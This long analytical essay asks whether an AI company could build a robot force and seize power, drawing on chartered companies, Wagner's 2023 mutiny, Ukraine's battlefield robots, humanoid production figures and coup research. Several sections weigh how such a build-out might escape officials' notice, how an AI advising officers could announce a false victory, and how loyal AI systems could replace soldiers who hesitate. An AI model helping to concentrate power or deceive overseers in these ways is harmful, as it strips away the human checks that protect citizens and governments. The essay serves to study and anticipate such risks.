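Other companies have sold force. In January 1997 the government of Papua New Guinea agreed to pay Sandline International, a British firm run by a former army officer, $36 million to defeat rebels on the island of Bougainville. The rebels had shut down one of the world's largest copper mines. Sandline brought in a few dozen fighters, mostly South African, and ordered attack helicopters.

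The country's soldiers resented the deal. In March their commander, Jerry Singirok, had the mercenaries arrested and called on the prime minister, Julius Chan, to resign. Chan dismissed him, but crowds and soldiers surrounded parliament, and Chan stepped aside within ten days. The mercenaries left without fighting the rebels. Sandline had a valid contract, and a tribunal later ruled that the government still owed it the unpaid half of the fee, but the company could not carry out the contract once the army opposed it.

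Wagner, a Russian mercenary company that first fought in Ukraine in 2014, went much further. Its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had made money from state catering contracts. Private military companies had no legal basis in Russia, but the state gave Wagner weapons and used it in Syria and several African countries. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Wagner recruited tens of thousands of convicts. President Putin later said that the government had paid Wagner's fighters about 86 billion roubles, around a billion dollars, in one year.

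In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all such groups to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. He refused. On 24 June his men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost unopposed, and a column drove towards Moscow. His forces shot down several military aircraft and killed at least ten airmen. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the military leadership, not Putin. That evening, when by his account the column was 200 kilometres from Moscow, he accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus and turned back. He died in a plane crash on 23 August.

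Wagner had gone from selling force to commanding it, because its fighters obeyed Prigozhin when he and the state gave opposite orders. His march lasted about a day and came closer to threatening a major government than anything the East India Company did at home. Few regular units tried to stop him, but almost none joined him, and he did not control the supplies or money that kept his men in the field.

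### Factories that shoot down drones

Ukraine is now delegating force to ordinary businesses because its air force cannot protect every factory and power station from Russian drone attacks. Melnychenko's *A private air defence system has been launched in Ukraine* describes a pilot scheme, approved in November 2025 and amended in March 2026, that lets companies set up their own air defence units. Companies can use trained staff or licensed security firms, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine lets companies build their own air defense*. razomua.media's *Business Protects Itself* reports that the businesses pay for the units.

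The first unit in Ukraine's private air defence initiative to see combat shot down several drones in the Kharkiv region, including Shaheds, which are long-range attack drones (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Private air defense is now operational*). By the time 25 companies had joined, the total was more than ten (Ukrinform's *Svyrydenko*), a tiny share of the drones Russia launches. By June 2026 thirty companies had authorisation, about half of them operators of critical infrastructure (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Thirty companies have already joined the private air defense initiative*).

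The units work under air force command, using approved weapons to defend particular sites against drones and other low-flying threats. Kyiv Post stresses that they are not freelance contractors. The companies own the weapons but, unlike Wagner, must follow the military's orders about using them. The arrangement will be harder to supervise after the war, when the companies may want to keep what they paid for.

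In February 2023, four months before Wagner's march, the Russian government also allowed the state-controlled oil company Gazprom Neft to set up a private security organisation.

An AI company could ask for something like Ukraine's scheme, since its data centres would be obvious targets in a war and American guards currently have no authority to shoot down drones. If Congress gave guards that authority on Ukrainian terms, the companies would legally own some military equipment but would not command it.

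### How far the old pattern applies to AI companies

These companies mostly got their force from a state, used it far from home against weaker rulers, paid for it out of taxes, and eventually lost it to their home state. Each part has exceptions, and some parts fit AI companies better than others.

The state's permission mattered most while a company was weak. By 1765 the East India Company could extract a grant by winning a battle at Buxar, but it would never have got there without the charter that had protected its monopoly for 160 years. The Pinkertons at Homestead had no public authority and lost in a day. No government has given an AI company anything like a charter for war. But Phillips and Sharman trace such grants to states that could not do the job themselves, and states could find themselves in that position again. The United States has plenty of soldiers, but it launches most of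 its large military satellites on one company's rockets. In the newsletter essay *The Charter*, Herbst (2026) asks what happens to a government that relies on private firms for its most dangerous work and could not manage without them. He notes that the East India Company grew under the state's protection until the state could deal with it only in a crisis.

Distance helped companies because their opponents were often weaker than a European state and their own governments could not see what they were doing. When a company met a strong opponent, it usually lost. The Mughals beat the English in the 1680s, the Portuguese drove the Dutch West India Company out of Brazil in the 1650s, and the Boers beat Jameson. An American AI company would lack the protection of distance because its main facilities are within easy reach of the police. Secrecy might partly make up for this, because officials can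 watch a building without knowing what the models inside it can do. A company could also do as earlier ones did and build up force abroad, in a small country that badly wants its investment. That would put the country's people at risk long before it threatened Washington.

Taxes were necessary because soldiers must be paid every month, whether or not the company makes a profit. This condition offers the least reassurance today, because the largest technology companies have grown rich without governing anybody. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend between $735 billion and $750 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, about half of what the US military is requesting for its whole budget next year, according to a tally Herbst cites. But their income is less secure than a land tax, because customers can leave and Bengal's farmers could not. A company that attacked its own government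 would also lose access to its banks, just as Prigozhin would have lost the state's payments.

The state got its power back in every case, but this took anywhere from days in Papua New Guinea to 85 years in India. Governments acted fastest when they were threatened directly. Ministers could tolerate the East India Company for decades because it sent money to London and kept its soldiers in Asia, whereas Prigozhin was dead two months after he marched on Moscow. Dalrymple thinks the tools for breaking up corporate power still exist but that today's governments lack "the political nerve to use them", according to Common Dreams. The past cases are more encouraging than that about open rebellion, but discouraging about companies that stay useful to the government while they gain power over somebody else.

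All these governments were also stronger than the company by the time they acted. By 1858 Britain had a modern army and civil service, which it had lacked when it first relied on the Company. States were catching up with companies throughout the period. If AI companies' abilities grow faster than governments' do, waiting would instead leave governments weaker relative to the companies.

### Mukunda's comparison

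Mukunda uses the East India Company to warn that AI companies are competing for political power as well as for customers. His comparison works best on influence over legislatures. The Company's shareholders and employees sat in Parliament and voted on its future, and AI billionaires now spend millions on congressional primaries. He notes that the executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the 2026 G7 summit and were treated like peers of the national leaders, and says that the companies could one day be the ones inviting the leaders.

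Mukunda calls the Company the first company-state, but the Dutch company has a better claim, because it combined permanent capital with powers of war half a century earlier. He also describes the Company as answerable only to its shareholders. That was nearly true in 1765, but by the time it had anything like the 260,000 soldiers he mentions, a government board had been able to direct its wars for decades.

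He argues that the valuations of AI companies make sense only if one of them becomes a monopoly. The Company's monopoly was granted by law, and Parliament could vote to abolish it, as it did in 1813 and 1833. An AI monopoly could be harder to end because it would rest on better technology, which a legislature can't repeal, although it could force the AI company to share or sell that technology.

Dalrymple draws the same comparison, but with a difference: the Regulating Act was meant to restrain a company's violence, whereas in 2026 the Trump administration punished Anthropic for insisting on its own limits on violence. He also thinks the Company did at least as much damage in Britain as abroad, because ministers ended up making policy to keep it solvent. Their efforts to help it sell tea contributed to the loss of the thirteen American colonies.

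The East India Company relied on soldiers in India and on shares, jobs and loans in London, and it never used its army against the British government. Its history is therefore better evidence that a rich company can shape its own country's laws than that it can overthrow its own country's government. If Mukunda is right that drones could spare an AI company the need for soldiers, this history understates the danger from AI companies, because the East India Company had to recruit, pay and persuade its soldiers.

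## Whether a company could build a robot force before it was stopped

A company could use robots instead of recruiting soldiers only if the robots could fight and keep order, and only if it could build enough of them before anyone intervened. The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of how well robots fight. Ukraine's army has far fewer soldiers than Russia's, so it has a strong reason to send machines into danger instead of people.

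### Robots at the front

Dozens of machines took part in the assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, with no Ukrainian soldiers on the field, and then set up a defensive perimeter around the ground they had taken, according to Palladium. Missions like this have since become routine. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes an operation in summer 2025 in which two Russian soldiers surrendered to robots and drones whose pilot was miles away. The unit's commander called it the first capture of its kind, a claim the reporters found hard to corroborate. He wanted to replace a third of his infantry with machines during 2026. President Zelensky said in April that robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. They carried out more than 25,000 in August alone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions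 a Month*. Both figures come from the Ukrainian government or media it backs, and include supply runs and evacuations of the wounded as well as attacks.

Robots can take a position more easily than they can hold it. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, wrote that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line. But Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without infantry. The best evidence against him is a single robot with a machine gun that held off a Russian advance for 45 days, according to the army corps that used it. Even that robot needed people to do light maintenance and recharge it every two days.

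Robot attacks can also fail. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported in November that Russian drones had defeated the attack. He thought the defeat wouldn't matter much, because Ukraine is making so many of these robots that a later attack could succeed. Unlike an army at war, a company that attacked its own government would probably get only one attempt.

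### The people behind the machines

Ukraine's robots replace the people most likely to be shot, but they still need pilots and mechanics. Most also need a constant wireless link, which Russia tries to jam. To avoid jamming, both armies connect some machines to their pilots with fibre-optic cable, which limits the machines' range and movement.

Accounts differ on whether any of these weapons work without people. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, concluded that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield finds, selects and attacks targets by itself. Palladium says that both sides have used fully autonomous drones, which have killed people. The two may define autonomy differently, but neither describes an army that runs without human operators.

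AI has made the pilots' work easier. CSIS found that software guiding a drone over the last part of its flight raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, because the drone no longer needs a stable radio link or a highly skilled pilot. Such software was still rare in 2024, when Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI and its factories made about two million drones in total.

For someone planning to seize power, relying on pilots is a bigger problem than the hit rate, because any pilot could refuse an order or warn the police. A company with 10,000 robots and one pilot for each would have to recruit, pay and persuade 10,000 people, much as the East India Company did with its sepoys. A company could avoid this only if its robots could work by themselves or if a few trusted people could direct thousands of them.

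### How many robots factories make

Small drones are plentiful. Zelensky said in October 2024 that Ukraine could make four million a year, twice what it made that year. Putin said that Russia's forces had received more than 1.5 million in 2024. China doesn't publish a comparable military figure, but Chinese companies make most of the world's civilian drones and many of the parts in Ukrainian and Russian ones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that the world made 16 million drones in 2025.

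A drone can injure people or frighten them, but it can't walk a suspect to a police station or occupy a building. Humanoid robots are the machines most likely to do these things one day, and manufacturers made only about 16,000 of them in 2025.

Production is growing fast, though nobody knows exactly how fast. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 and expects more than 50,000 for the year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*). Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 for the same period and expects about 60,000 for the year (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Chinese industry bodies give much higher numbers. One claimed that Chinese makers alone had shipped more than 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*,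 2026), and the head of another said the figure was above 40,000 (Liao, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a humanoid. Agibot, the largest maker, includes wheeled robots with a human-shaped torso. Its rival Unitree objects to this and says it has built 18,000 two-legged robots, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

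Most of these robots do little useful work. By Counterpoint's count, about a third went into entertainment and shows, 27 per cent into research and producing data to train other robots, and 19 per cent into guiding people in public places. Only 12.8 per cent went to manufacturing and 4.9 per cent to logistics, or about 3,900 robots in six months. Smart Analytics Global says that more than 70 per cent went to "industrial and commercial" uses. Both counts can be right if a robot that greets visitors at a trade fair is classed as commercial.

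Tesla shows how hard it is to increase production, even for a company with car factories and plenty of money. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Tesla aimed to make several thousand Optimus humanoids that year. Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* reports that Counterpoint attributed to Tesla nearly 5 per cent of the year's 16,000 humanoid installations worldwide, which is fewer than 800 robots.

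### Musk's "robot army"

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has called these robots an army. On a call in October 2025, he asked investors to approve a pay package that could be worth $1 trillion and would increase his share of the company. One of the package's targets was a million Optimus robots. If Tesla built them, he asked, "do I have at least a strong influence over this robot army?" He said he meant "not control, but a strong influence", according to Futurism. The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty* quotes him as saying he would not feel comfortable building the army without that influence. Shareholders approved the package two weeks later.

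Musk may have used "army" only to mean a very large number of robots. He was arguing about votes in a car company, and Tesla presents Optimus as a worker for factories and homes. He also said that he wanted enough votes for influence but "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025).

The power to fire Musk would be a safeguard if the robots took their instructions from the company and the board could quickly change who gave those instructions. It would protect much less if he had private access to the software that runs the robots. Shareholders voted on how much of Tesla Musk should own, not on who could command a million robots. No law requires a robot maker to tell its shareholders, or anyone else, who can command its robots.

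### Matching the police of one city

New York City has about 34,000 police officers. If a robot could do everything an officer does, which no robot can today, and cost $100,000, a force of that size with one robot per officer would cost roughly $3.4 billion. Unitree has advertised small humanoids for less than $20,000, but a machine that could do police work would surely cost more.

Replacing each of New York's 34,000 officers with a robot would cost $3.4 billion. A company might need fewer robots than that, because robots can work longer hours. An officer works perhaps 1,700 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so about 6,600 officers are on duty on average. If each robot worked half the time and spent the rest charging or under repair, about 13,000 would be enough.

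But New York's police depend on most people obeying them. The US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgents gives a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers or police for every thousand residents. For New York, that would mean about 170,000 robots, though the evidence behind the rule is thin.

| | 13,000 robots | 34,000 robots | 170,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at $100,000 each | $1.3 billion | $3.4 billion | $17 billion |
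| Time at the whole world's 2026 output (about 50,000 a year) | 3 months | 8 months | 3.4 years |
| Time at Agibot's output (about 19,400 a year) | 8 months | 21 months | 9 years |
| Time at the output of all makers outside China (about 1,100 a year) | 12 years | 31 years | 155 years |

The last row uses Smart Analytics Global's finding that Chinese companies made more than 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. An American company could not easily buy a robot force from them. In July 2026 Washington banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and their parts on national security grounds, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*.

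Money is a much smaller obstacle. Replacing New York's police force with humanoids would cost about a seventh of what SpaceX expects to spend on the initial stages of its computing centre at Starbase. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid now costs $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $18 an hour, having humanoids work as many hours as New York's officers do would cost about $1 billion a year.

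The plan would not work if people controlled the robots remotely, because keeping a pilot for each of the 6,600 robots on duty around the clock would take about 34,000 pilots, as many people as the police force has now.

### What a build-out would need, and who would see it

A company that couldn't buy enough robots would have to make them. The closest existing example is RoboFab, a factory owned by the American company Agility Robotics. According to Denain and Rivière, it covers 70,000 square feet, makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year and aims to make 10,000. They assume that 6,000 is more realistic. At that output per square foot, a factory making 34,000 robots a year would need about 400,000 square feet, the size of a large warehouse, and nearly 3,000 workers at RoboFab's planned staffing. At the top of RoboFab's current range, 500 a year, it would need a building almost as big as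 Tesla's Texas factory.

A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting an American car plant can take six to ten months. Builders, planning officials and neighbours would all see the work, but they would have little reason to worry, because companies and local mayors usually welcome a new robot factory.

Parts would be harder to get discreetly. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes enough suitable reducers for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if they were used for nothing else. A company making 34,000 would need about 7 per cent of the scarcest types. The manufacturers, which are mostly Japanese and Chinese, would notice an order of that size, so the Japanese or Chinese government might hear about it before the US government did.

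Officials would learn very little about a robot force from a company's electricity use. If each robot used half a kilowatt, 34,000 of them running at once would draw 17 megawatts. The largest AI data centres use tens of times as much, so a company could run its whole robot force on the power it already buys for one of them.

Explosives and testing grounds are different because they suggest weapons. In the United States, anyone who makes explosives needs a federal licence, and inspectors must visit licence holders at least every three years. Testing weapons takes a lot of empty land and often closed airspace, and commercial satellites regularly photograph such sites. An ordinary software company would struggle to explain either. A weapons maker has lawful reasons for both, although the Pentagon, as its customer, would probably be watching. A force meant for police work would need few explosives,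 so it would be harder to tell from a fleet of warehouse robots.

Outsiders would therefore see almost everything the company built. They would find it much harder to tell what it was for.

### What would have to change

Forethought, whose coup report describes a company rapidly building its own army, accepts that this could not happen today. Building military force is slow and takes many people, so any private army "would be noticed and shut down" long before it could challenge a national one. At least one of these things would have to change for that to stop being true:

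1. Robots do the work of the thousands of people who would otherwise build and operate the force, so that hardly anyone could expose it.
2. The company produces a usable force in less time than officials need to investigate and act.
3. Machines that the company makes for ordinary work can become a fighting force with little more than new software.
4. Officials notice but can't stop it, because the company's AI is far better than theirs or because they can't agree on what to do.

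The third is probably the closest. A humanoid that can lift boxes and open doors in a warehouse has most of the body it would need to guard a building, and mainly lacks skill. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of "an extremely drunk person", but added that they were improving rapidly. Factories, by contrast, still need thousands of workers.

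The fourth depends least on technology. Wagner was widely known in Russia for years before it marched on Moscow, and the government armed it because it was useful. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a fictional scenario in which robotics companies become self-sufficient by 2029 and governments feel threatened, but legislators split along party lines over how to regulate them. The government uses force only after one company attacks a foreign country without permission and then hacks its own government. The war that follows kills almost everyone. The story isn't evidence that any of this will happen, but political deadlock is one of its more believable parts, because a company with a million useful robots would have customers, employees and shareholders who didn't want the government to interfere.

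Forethought recommends that governments closely supervise AI weapons research once it becomes powerful enough, and that private companies never do it alone. That would help against a company designing weapons, but it would do less about the third change, since a company could develop a very capable warehouse robot without doing any weapons research.

### How fast robots could multiply

Whether a company could build a robot force before the government stopped it depends partly on how quickly robots could build more robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that industrial output might double "every few years or even months" once AI and robots can replace nearly all skilled labour. The two main barriers it names are teaching robots to move as flexibly as people and making them cheaply. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better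 AI to solve the first. They think robot costs might fall by about a fifth each time total production doubles, as solar panel costs did.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used data on American industry to estimate a doubling time of roughly one year. He explained in an interview with Forethought that his method starts from input-output tables, the official statistics on what each industry buys from the others. He uses these to estimate how much an economy would have to produce to copy itself if labour were free. Suppose that all its machines and buildings were worth a year and a half of its output, not counting the output needed to replace whatever wore out. If it put all the remaining output into more machines and buildings, it would double in about a year. Binder thinks roughly annual doubling would be possible even with heavy regulation.

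In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for much faster growth, with doubling every week. They describe a progression from AI that directs human workers, to machines that copy themselves, to factories that assemble products atom by atom. Nobody has built such a factory, so weekly doubling is the most speculative of these estimates.

The time a government has to respond depends on how quickly the number of robots doubles. It takes about ten doublings to turn a thousand robots into a million. At one doubling a year, officials would have about ten years to notice and act, and several elections would take place in that time. At one a month they would have about ten months, and at one a week about ten weeks.

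These estimates describe a whole economy, and output of a single product can grow faster if the economy concentrates on it. Denain and Rivière found that American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War, and production of tanks about 4.5-fold. But the government was directing entire industries to make them. A company would have to persuade suppliers to drop their other customers without telling them why.

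Denain and Rivière also estimated how many humanoids factories could make if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. They think output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Much of 2028 would go into building factories. They assumed that ordinary engineers and managers would be in charge and mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots, so a company with superhuman AI might do better. But their estimate covers the whole world, and a company trying to arm itself secretly would have only part of that output.

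### Slower than software

A company can copy a model onto thousands of computers in an afternoon, but every robot requires materials to be mined and parts to be machined and shipped. This gives governments time to respond that they might not have against a purely digital threat, and it gives the company's rivals time to catch up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have usually been only a few months apart. If a company had a three-month lead and needed two years to build a robot factory, its competitors would have equally good AI long before the factory produced its first robot.

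The best reply is Ajeya Cotra's argument that AI could speed up AI research, which could turn a three-month lead into a very large one. Forethought expects that a single AI project will eventually do more military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Better designs might make up for a small number of robots. But someone still has to build prototypes, break them and build better ones, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower progress in fields that need expensive or slow experiments. They think simulation and careful planning would make up for much of this. That seems plausible for teaching robots to walk, which engineers already do largely in simulation, but less plausible for preparing a force that must work on its first day against an army it has never fought.

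### The state's head start

States already have the weapons a company would be trying to build, and soldiers trained to use them. Ukraine and Russia order drones by the million. An alarmed government could also use its legal powers to put its own orders first and take the output of the factories the company was relying on. Governments can buy good AI too, as the Pentagon already does.

A company wouldn't have to defeat the whole military to seize a capital, since small forces have carried out coups while the rest of the army stood aside. But soldiers often stand aside because they don't want to shoot fellow soldiers, or because they expect the plotters to win. They wouldn't be reluctant to shoot a company's robots, so the company would have to win quickly enough to make resistance look pointless, or persuade some officers to support it.

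The head start would shrink if the army came to depend on robots. A government that wanted a million of them would probably buy them from whichever company made the best ones, and its orders would pay for that company's factories. The company would have a legal reason to hold explosives, use testing grounds and employ people who know how to fight, and the government would help it get scarce parts. Selling robots to the army would therefore bring a company close to having a large force much faster than building one in secret, though the company would have to keep some control over the robots after it sold them.

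## How many people must cooperate to seize and hold power

An AI company probably lacks people who would fight for it more than it lacks weapons. Americans own something like 400 million guns, and a rich company could lawfully buy enough rifles for several battalions. It would struggle to find that many people willing to point those rifles at Congress on a chief executive's orders, and to keep obeying once the army arrived. Robots matter so much in this debate because they might carry out such orders. Research on coups and uprisings gives some idea of how much obedience a seizure of power needs, and from whom.

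### Who leads coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to unseat the chief executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. It lists 457 attempts in 94 countries. Almost exactly half (227) succeeded, and only 12 of the attempts took place in Europe. The University of Illinois Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has a broader scope and counts 472 successful coups, 408 failed ones and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026.

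Most coup leaders already command soldiers. Eschenauer-Engler (2023), in *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises*, presents data that she and Bastian Herre collected on coup leaders from 1950 to 2020. Of the 452 attempts whose leaders they could identify, senior officers led 46 per cent, mid-ranking officers 33 per cent, junior officers 14 per cent and civilians 8 per cent (35 attempts).

About half of the civilians' attempts succeeded, but that rate is a poor guide to a chief executive's chances. Eschenauer-Engler's cases come from Powell and Thyne, who count only plotters from within the state, so the figures would leave out an attempt by a businessman with no state position. One of the successful civilians was the crown prince of Qatar, who was already the country's defence minister when he deposed his father in 1995.

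An attempt also counts as civilian if no active soldier led it, even if soldiers supported it. Powell and Thyne point out that civilians in government often start a coup alone, and that the military later decides whether it will work. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia failed because he couldn't win support throughout the army. The data don't show how many of the civilians who succeeded had soldiers' support, but it is hard to think of one who had none.

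Senior officers had the highest success rate, while mid-ranking and junior officers succeeded in only about 36 per cent of their coup attempts. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) sorted plotters by their place in the political elite and also found that those at the top were much more likely to succeed. If coups were battles, we would expect majors and colonels to succeed more often, because they command the units that do the fighting.

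### What officers expect of one another

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, offers an explanation in *Seizing Power* (2014), which combines interviews with statistics on 471 coup attempts. According to War on the Rocks, most of the officers he interviewed said their own politics had little to do with their choice. They felt that their own interests and their responsibility to their soldiers required them to join whichever side was more likely to win. Singh rejects the idea that coups are like battles, won by the stronger side, or like elections, won by the more popular side.

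Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that he starts from a standard example called the battle of the sexes. A couple prefer different entertainments for the evening, but each would rather go to the other's choice than go alone. Officers may similarly prefer different governments, but most want above all to avoid a split army and civil war.

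Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a loyal officer values an army united behind the government at 2, an army united behind the plotters at 1 and a divided army at 0. If he thinks the rest of the army will join the coup with probability *p*, joining is worth *p* to him and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − *p*). He should join if *p* is above two-thirds, even though he prefers the government. An officer who prefers the plotters, and so swaps the 2 and the 1, should still stay with the government unless *p* is above one-third.

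A plotter's main task is to raise *p*. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. A general can do this more easily than a captain because officers are more likely to believe that he speaks for the army. Radio and television help because every officer hears the announcement and knows that the others have heard it too. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters held President Gorbachev for three days, but state television showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank, and the army's support for the coup collapsed.

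A chief executive with no troops would start with *p* close to zero. No officer would have reason to think the rest of the army would follow him, and whoever joined first would take an enormous risk. An AI system that advised the whole officer corps could try to change this by announcing a victory that hadn't happened, as Forethought imagines. But officers could check the claim by phoning one another or looking outside. The trick would probably work better for a president, whose orders officers already expect their colleagues to obey.

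Forethought similarly argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing the soldiers with copies of one AI model would remove this obstacle, because the copies would have little need to guess what the others would do. Such an army would be unlikely to split, so an opponent would probably have no waverers to win over.

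### Soldiers who held back in Seoul

In December 2024 South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol tried to shut down parliament, and the people he relied on were slow to help. Powell and Thyne would not call this a coup, because they exclude seizures of power by sitting leaders. Yoon was also the army's lawful commander-in-chief, an advantage no company has.

Yoon declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December. A military decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demanded it, so the outcome depended on whether enough of them could reach the chamber and vote. Prosecutors later counted about 1,600 soldiers and more than 3,000 police in the operation.

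Officers responsible for Seoul's airspace held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because they didn't know the purpose of the flight. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, testified that Yoon told him by phone to break down the doors and drag the Assembly members out. Kwak said he thought this was illegal and did not pass the order on. Yoon denied giving it. A colonel testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. Some soldiers broke windows to get into the building, but they mostly avoided hurting the staff who blocked the corridors. A large crowd also got in the way outside.

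At about one in the morning, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. It said the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Hardly anyone mutinied, but people asked for clarification, drove slowly or didn't pass on an order, and the resulting delay of two or three hours gave parliament enough time. Robots might not cause such a delay. They would probably either refuse to clear the chamber or clear it before most members had arrived.

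Soldiers may not always behave like this. In May 1980, South Korean troops enforcing martial law in the city of Gwangju killed well over a hundred people. Everyone involved in 2024 knew about Gwangju, and by then the country had been a democracy for more than thirty years.

### The theory that rule rests on obedience

Hannah Arendt, a German-American political theorist, built a general account of politics on this kind of dependence. In *On Violence* (1970) she argued that power and violence are nearly opposites, whereas Weber had defined the state by its use of force. She held that power belongs to a group and lasts only while the group acts together. Violence relies on tools and can let one person control many. She thought no government had ever ruled by violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers, and his weapons are useless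 if they stop obeying him.

Arendt thought that only robot soldiers could reverse power's basic advantage over violence, by removing the human element and letting one man destroy anyone he liked by pressing a button. This was science fiction when she wrote it, but today's worries about AI and coups are largely about it coming true.

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that rulers have no power of their own because they depend on other people's labour, skills, money and willingness to punish, all of which people can withdraw. He listed 198 ways to resist without violence, including mock funerals and general strikes.

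Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist who shared many of Sharp's aims, objected in 1989 that Sharp treats obedience too much as an individual choice. A clerk who refuses an order may lose his salary and home while someone else does the job, so institutions can keep people obedient even if few of them want to obey. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't contradict Sharp's claim that the ruler needs somebody to do the clerk's work.

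A ruler who doesn't need his subjects is a bigger problem for Sharp's theory. The Dutch East India Company wanted the Banda Islands' nutmeg, not the islanders' labour, and later brought in enslaved workers from elsewhere. The islanders could not have stopped the conquest by going on strike. An AI company that could run its factories and data centres with machines would be in a similar position towards everyone else.

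### Crowds and the people sent to stop them

The best-known evidence for Sharp's view is Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). It compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent.

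They attributed this mainly to the number of people who take part. More people will join a march than a guerrilla army, and a large, varied crowd is more likely to include relatives and neighbours of the police. The police may then refuse to shoot. Large movements can also cause damage through strikes and boycotts.

Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Activists began to treat this as a law, but in 2020 Chenoweth warned against doing so and named two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in the uprising that began in 2011. Bahrain's ruling family survived protests by more than 6 per cent of the population with the help of troops from Saudi Arabia, who had fewer relatives among the protesters than local soldiers did.

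Critics have questioned the original comparison too. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that Chenoweth and Stephan had left out some campaigns, and that many of the "nonviolent" ones involved riots and stone-throwing. He found that campaigns with such unarmed violence succeeded about as often as peaceful ones. People may also tend to choose peaceful protest where they already have a good chance of winning.

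Both nonviolent and violent resistance have become less successful. By Chenoweth's count, about a third of the nonviolent campaigns that ended in the 2010s succeeded, compared with about two-thirds in the 1990s. Only around one in ten violent campaigns succeeded in the 2010s. Chenoweth suggested that governments had learned from one another, and that movements had come to rely too much on street protests, which are easier to organise online than strikes. No government had replaced its riot police with robots by then, so robots can't explain the decline. They could lower the success rate further, because police officers may hold back when their neighbours are in the crowd, and robots would not.

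### The argument that AI removes the need for supporters

Forethought argues that people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and that a leader could remove this check by giving their jobs to AI systems loyal only to him. Machines would replace soldiers who might hesitate, as soldiers did in Seoul, and would do the work of anyone who went on strike. After taking power, the leader could replace even the people who had helped him.

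That last step may be the most important for holding power. Eschenauer-Engler notes that since 1945 autocrats have lost office to coups more often than to anything else, so the people around them have been their greatest danger. If a ruler had no human subordinates, only the machines would be close enough to overthrow him.

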